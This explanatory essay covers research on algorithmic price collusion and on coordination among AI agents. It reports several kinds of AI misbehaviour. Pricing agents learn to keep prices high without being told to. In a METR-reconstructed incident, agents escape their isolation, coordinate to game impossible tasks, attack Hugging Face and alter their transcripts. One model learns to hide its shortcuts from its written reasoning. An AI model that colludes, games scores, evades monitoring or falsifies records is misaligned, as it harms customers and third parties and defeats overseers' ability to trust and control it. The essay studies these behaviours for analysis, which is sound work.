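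This last result is a problem for anyone who has only the prices. An observer who began recording after the talking stopped would see sellers silently keeping their prices high, as successful tacit colluders do. Knowing the number of sellers would help her somewhat. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared experimental markets of two, four and six sellers and found that pairs colluded tacitly more easily than larger groups. Equally high prices are therefore weaker evidence of talking in a market with two sellers than in a market with more.

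Fonseca and colleagues conclude that conditions which make collusion easier may not predict cartels, since firms that can already keep prices high without one have less reason to risk setting one up. This supports Kaplow's complaint. It also means a court should be careful about treating a small number of sellers as a plus factor, because such conditions make firms more likely to succeed in keeping prices high whether or not they form a cartel.

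In laboratory markets studied by Maximilian Andres and colleagues, communication between sellers raised prices only when it was very explicit about how the cartel would behave, and it had no effect when a participant expressly distanced themselves from it. Evidence that executives met is therefore much weaker than evidence that they discussed what each would charge. But these experiments compare averages across groups, while a court has to judge a single industry whose competitive price it may not know.

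### Programs that learn to charge high prices

Many companies now leave pricing to software, which may never communicate with rivals except through the prices it sets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program had a table estimating how profitable each of 15 prices would be after every possible pair of prices in the previous period. It chose at random at first, updated one estimate after each period, and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest estimate almost every time.

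Nobody had told the programs to collude. After hundreds of thousands of periods or more, their profits were typically 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues did not consider this proof of collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. To an economist, collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes price cuts unprofitable.

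They therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow what they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that made the cut lost more than it gained. Prices also depended on the value of future profits, as they do in the petrol station example. When δ was 0.35, too low for even a permanent price war to deter a cut from the monopoly price, the programs achieved only 16% of the possible gain.

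In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. But when they forced one program to raise its price, its rival also responded by cutting its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every starting point eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. In those pairs, prices would have returned to their earlier pattern after any disturbance, so their return to high levels after a price cut doesn't show that the programs were restoring cooperation.

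A strict punishment scheme could respond to price rises too, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge, so they ran other tests:

- **A rival that really punishes:** They matched each program with one that would charge a high price until somebody undercut it, and the competitive price forever after. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.
- **A better way to cheat:** They calculated the most profitable response to each program's fixed rule, which could involve any series of price changes. It earned 17.5% more on average than continuing as before.
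- **A new partner:** When they matched programs from different pairs without further learning, a measure of how far prices were above the competitive level fell by 80%.

They conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting before they found the profitable cuts. Calculating the best response is a demanding test, since a real competitor would not know the program's complete rule. The average gain also fell to 10.4% in five pairs that trained until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues' programs had. But the results show that a price cut followed by a price war and a recovery is not enough to identify a punishment scheme.

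Newer programs may behave differently. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more advanced learning method, which could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made one-period price cuts unprofitable. These results answer some of the doubts about slow learning, but leave open whether a longer series of cuts would be profitable.

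*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) cites research that found German petrol stations' margins rose in two-station markets when both stations adopted pricing algorithms. The higher margins show that customers paid more, but they don't show whether the software punished price cuts.

### Language models and price wars

Language models don't need a long period of trial and error in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. They told the agents to seek high long-run profits and did not mention collusion. In each period, an agent saw past prices and its own results, and wrote plans for its next turn.

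GPT-4 agents set prices above the competitive level under both sets of instructions that Fish and colleagues compared. When the instructions simply repeated the importance of profit, total profits came close to those of a monopoly. Prices were lower when the instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Agents given either set answered correctly when asked whether undercutting sells more, so the difference did not come from new information.

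The written plans provided evidence that Calvano and colleagues' tables could not. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran that period. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Using sentences about undercutting instead lowered prices by about the same amount.

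Inserting a plan also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected prices. But the notes were erased in both cases and prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the plans must have made a difference. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, so the experiment is better evidence that such plans can raise prices than that they caused most of the increase.

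Fish and colleagues also told some agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, and prices hardly changed. The agents could still have been weighing future punishments. In the petrol station example, an owner keeps the price high unless next week's dollar is worth less than about 37 cents today, so a vague preference for earlier profits need not change the price set by a seller who weighs future punishments.

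In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices, and got a similar result. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Other researchers are now looking for remedies. One such study, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), applies similar tests for rewards and punishments.

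### Pricing software in court

If two companies independently buy software and the programs learn to keep prices high, a court would struggle to find the agreement that *Theatre Enterprises* requires. The companies may not know what their software has learned. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered no, so a seller who asked first could be falsely reassured. A court could more easily find an agreement if rivals knowingly gave their private data to the same pricing service, each expecting the others to follow its recommendations. That would resemble the distributors' response to the letter in *Interstate Circuit*.

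In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies not to rely on their ignorance, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance" in a speech that Fish and colleagues quote. States can also regulate pricing software directly, without having to prove an agreement in each case. But PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting.

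An expert witness could test pricing software in ways that are impossible with executives, by restoring two programs to an earlier state, changing one price and seeing how each responds, or by running either one against a new rival. But plaintiffs would normally need the court's help to obtain the programs, and under *Twombly* they must first allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Until they have the programs, they may be able to observe little more than the prices.

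## Groups of AI agents

An AI agent here is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. An observer can run the same group of agents again with one condition changed, and can read the messages they exchange and the reasoning they write before they act. She can rarely do either with people.

### A store that seemed private

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, used reruns to test whether agents would use each other's work without being told that other agents existed. Each of four agents received a short arithmetic task and access to a store where it could save a value under a name and look it up later. All four agents shared one store, but the instructions presented it as a convenience for the agent's own work.

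Two of the four tasks were halves of a single problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another those of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could work out the answer alone because it didn't have the other's number, but the task text named both sums, C_A and C_B.

All four agents first looked in the store and found it empty. Each then saved its own result. When the two agents with half a problem looked again, they saw the name they needed, read the value and multiplied 34 by 39. Both submitted 1,326.

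Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models this way, and a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol without access to the original system. A follow-up varied two conditions in both versions. One change gave each agent a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. The other removed the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". The table shows what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in 50 runs of each combination, with the number from the original version first and the number from the rebuilt version second.

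| Store | Told to check again | At least one of the pair saved a result | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 49, 47 |
| Shared | No | 28, 23 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Private | No | 27, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

No pair succeeded with private stores, so the shared store was the agents' only way of getting the missing value. The instruction to check again mattered because every agent with half a problem looked in the shared store at its first step, when the store was still empty. With the instruction, 99 of 100 agents in one version and 97 of 100 in the other looked again after their partner had saved its result, and all of them read it, while without the instruction none did.

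Some other models failed because they saved nothing for their partners to find. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents given half a problem never saved a result in 100 runs of the original experiment. But when the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, both agents answered correctly in every run.

### Success without evidence of a plan

Successful runs alone don't show whether the two agents shared a plan. An inverse-planning model that treated the pair as one mind would explain these runs very well, but the agents would make the same moves if each cared only about its own task and treated the store as a place to look for values. The runs without the instruction help to separate these explanations. An agent counting on a partner would have a reason to look again without a reminder, yet the typical GPT-6 Astra agent looked once, found nothing and never went back. The successful pairs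 resemble Jasper and Horace, the bank robbers who each disabled half of the security systems without learning about the other.

GPT-6 Astra agents saved their results about as often when no other agent could read them as when others could. Abrahamsson and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were keeping notes for themselves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents couldn't tell a shared store from a private one, and an agent that hoped for a reader would have saved its results in either. They acknowledge that a proper test would have to vary what the writer can know about its readers.

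The agents' reasoning is more direct evidence. When an agent finds a value it didn't save, an observer can credit it with knowing that another agent saved the value, but the agent may never think of this. Of the 381 agents in the original experiment that had half a problem and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another worker, agent or process. Twenty of them did so before seeing any such entry, so they apparently got the idea from the wording of the task.

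Some reads were accidental. In the run with the digit sums, the other two agents had separate problems about number sequences, and both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second entry replaced the first. When the first agent checked its saved answer of 52, it found 77, noted that this was incorrect and submitted 52. An observer who saw in the log that one agent had read another's work could easily mistake this for cooperation.

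In one set of runs, most of the apparent coordination was accidental. When the second researcher first tried the experiment, with different wording, GPT-5 nano agents read each other's entries in 17 of 50 runs. None of the agents had asked what the store contained. They often chose names like "calc" and "temp", and in 61 of 76 reads the agent looked up a name it had used itself, under which another agent had since saved something else. No pair in these runs succeeded. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted only reads of names that the reader had not written to, the number of runs with such reads fell from 17 to two.

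The experiment made coordination easy in some ways. The task text gave both agents the same names for the missing sums, and all the agents in a run were copies of one model. Agents that had to invent their own names, or that came from different developers, might be less able to use each other's results.

### Measuring coordination in a guessing game

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for coordination in the statistics of agents' choices. Ten agents each named a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether their total was too high or too low. They did not know each other's guesses or the size of the group. If the total was 30 too low and all ten agents added 10, they would overshoot by 70. When all the agents respond alike, the total therefore tends to swing above and below the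 target, and it helps if some agents change their numbers while others keep theirs.

Riedl's measures separate different kinds of information. Two accurate thermometers in the same room provide *redundant* information about the temperature, because either would be enough. Now suppose a lamp lights up only when two tossed coins match. Neither coin alone reveals anything about the lamp, but the two together settle whether it is on. Information of this second kind, which is available only from several sources together, is *synergy*. The information that two sources give about something is the sum of four parts:

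total = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundant + synergistic

One of Riedl's tests looks for synergy in what two agents' current guesses reveal about the pair's next guesses. Another starts from the group's error, which is the difference between its total and the target:

S = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(*X*ₖ now; *V* next)

*V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the amount of information the first quantity gives about the second. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up. A third test measures how much information three agents' guesses together give about the next error.

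To see what values chance would produce, Riedl recalculated the measures after shuffling which agent had made which guess. He also shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation and personal values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. He found synergy in all three conditions. The guesses of three agents reliably carried information about the group's next error only in the third condition, where agents also differed most clearly in how they contributed. The groups' success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

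These findings come from pooling many groups. On the test that uses the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual groups had results significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. An observer of a single group could have concluded very little from that test.

The measures also do not show what agents believed. In the third condition, an instruction to think about others changed the pattern of guesses, but the agents may still have been wrong about the others. Nothing in the measures indicates that any agent considered what the others thought about that agent. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in simple models of contagion.

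Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task. They apply this rule to groups of agents, to teams of people and AI, and to attention heads, small components inside a single language model. Attention heads have no beliefs about one another, so synergy cannot be a sign of such beliefs. Synergy can also be absent when there is a plan. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised parts provide only redundant information, so dancers performing identical steps from one choreography would show no synergy.

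### Using common ground without noticing it

An experimenter can also change only what agents know about each other's knowledge. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) did this with a game based on the board game Dixit. A player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players pick that picture. Two players who have read the same stories can therefore do well by alluding to something the others haven't read.

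Ahuja and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same stories. In some games the researchers told the models that they shared these stories, and in others the models had to infer this from the last three rounds of play. The researchers then searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they were aware of the common ground.

| Model | Told about the common ground | Clues that used a story | Awareness in its reasoning | Score for giving clues |
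|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

GPT-5 rarely used the stories unless it knew that another player had them. Gemini used them anyway, apparently because they were in its context when it generated its clues, and scored at least as well. An observer who saw only Gemini's clues would probably have concluded that it knew what its partner had read. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may be better at inferring common ground.

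In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, Tianqi Song and colleagues propose a way to test for common knowledge itself. They would count a group as having approximate common knowledge of a fact when, close together in time, the agents' first- and second-order beliefs about it agree, the agents acknowledge each other's beliefs in their messages, and no agent changes its beliefs for at least three turns. So far they have published a design and predictions, but no results. In one condition, they plan to instruct agents to state what the others believe and to acknowledge it, so an agent that simply followed the instruction would produce the evidence they are looking for.

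### Shared projects on a message board

Messages and reasoning provided much stronger evidence of shared plans in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reconstructs the incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

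OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in a system they all used, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

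The agents' actions alone would have been ambiguous, because about 95% of the agents ran on one model and they had similar tasks and obstacles, so many could have made the same moves independently. In one small case, an agent created a personal mailbox on the message board, and about five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. Later, a third agent looked at an existing mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention, and created its own. A list of mailboxes would not have shown which agents had invented the idea and which had copied it.

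The messages show agents dividing up work. One agent took over another's research notes and then gave out hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this one. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on.

They also agreed on rules for shared resources. A resource could have an owner, and agents could post HOLD, VETO or STOP. In one team, a file belonging to agent B disappeared while B was silent. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent should write to that location. After considering how long another agent had waited in a similar case, D announced a countdown. No agent vetoed, so D put its copy in place. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over. Someone who could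 see only the files would have seen one disappear and another appear.

Some exchanges come close to the behaviour that Gilbert associates with joint commitment. One agent promised to try an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to postpone it, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The first agent mentioned fairness in its reasoning and decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. Bratman could explain the pressure as well as Gilbert could, because the agent had made a promise. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a stranger and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

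The rules did not give the agents common knowledge of what they had agreed. An agent that posts a proposal can't tell who has read it, like a general whose messenger has not come back. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before taking a risky step and treated silence as consent, though the others may not have seen the message in time.

The attack as a whole is less clearly a shared plan than the projects within it. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. An agent could have more than one motive. Most therefore had the same aim, but Searle's business-school graduates also share an aim without acting together. The agents may also have treated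 messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that their training had included collaboration in certain cases. But obedience does not easily explain why some agents volunteered to send information to the board after their own runs ended, when doing so could no longer help them.

### How complete the records were

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that had used the message board. The transcripts are good evidence of how those agents worked together, but not of how common this was among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. To check for gaps, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, so METR estimates that it had slightly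 more than 90% of the total.

METR found that agents had also altered some of the records, in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler changes.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. One of these analysing agents left out a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also suspected that the analysing agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and might exaggerate how well those agents had coordinated. Such exaggeration would affect a claim about shared plans more than a count of messages. The evidence is strongest where METR could match a message to its author's reasoning and to another agent's reply.

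### When reasoning leaves things out

Written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what led the agent to act. The agents on the message board wrote openly about cheating, even though they believed a scorer would check the record of their actions. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it considers is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to be careful about what they write there.

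*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in discussion did not show that it was taking fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

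An observer should therefore give more weight to a plan that appears in an agent's reasoning than to the absence of one, especially if she doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Ahuja and colleagues' low figures for awareness depend on what the models didn't write, and so does the finding that few agents in the shared-store experiment mentioned anyone else. An agent may also leave out a thought because it writes little. In the follow-up to the shared-store experiment, GPT-6 Astra did no separate reasoning in about two-fifths of its calls.

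The best check is to change the reasoning and run the agent again, as Fish and colleagues did with the plans of their pricing agents. METR could not do this with the main model in the July incident, because OpenAI had deactivated it.
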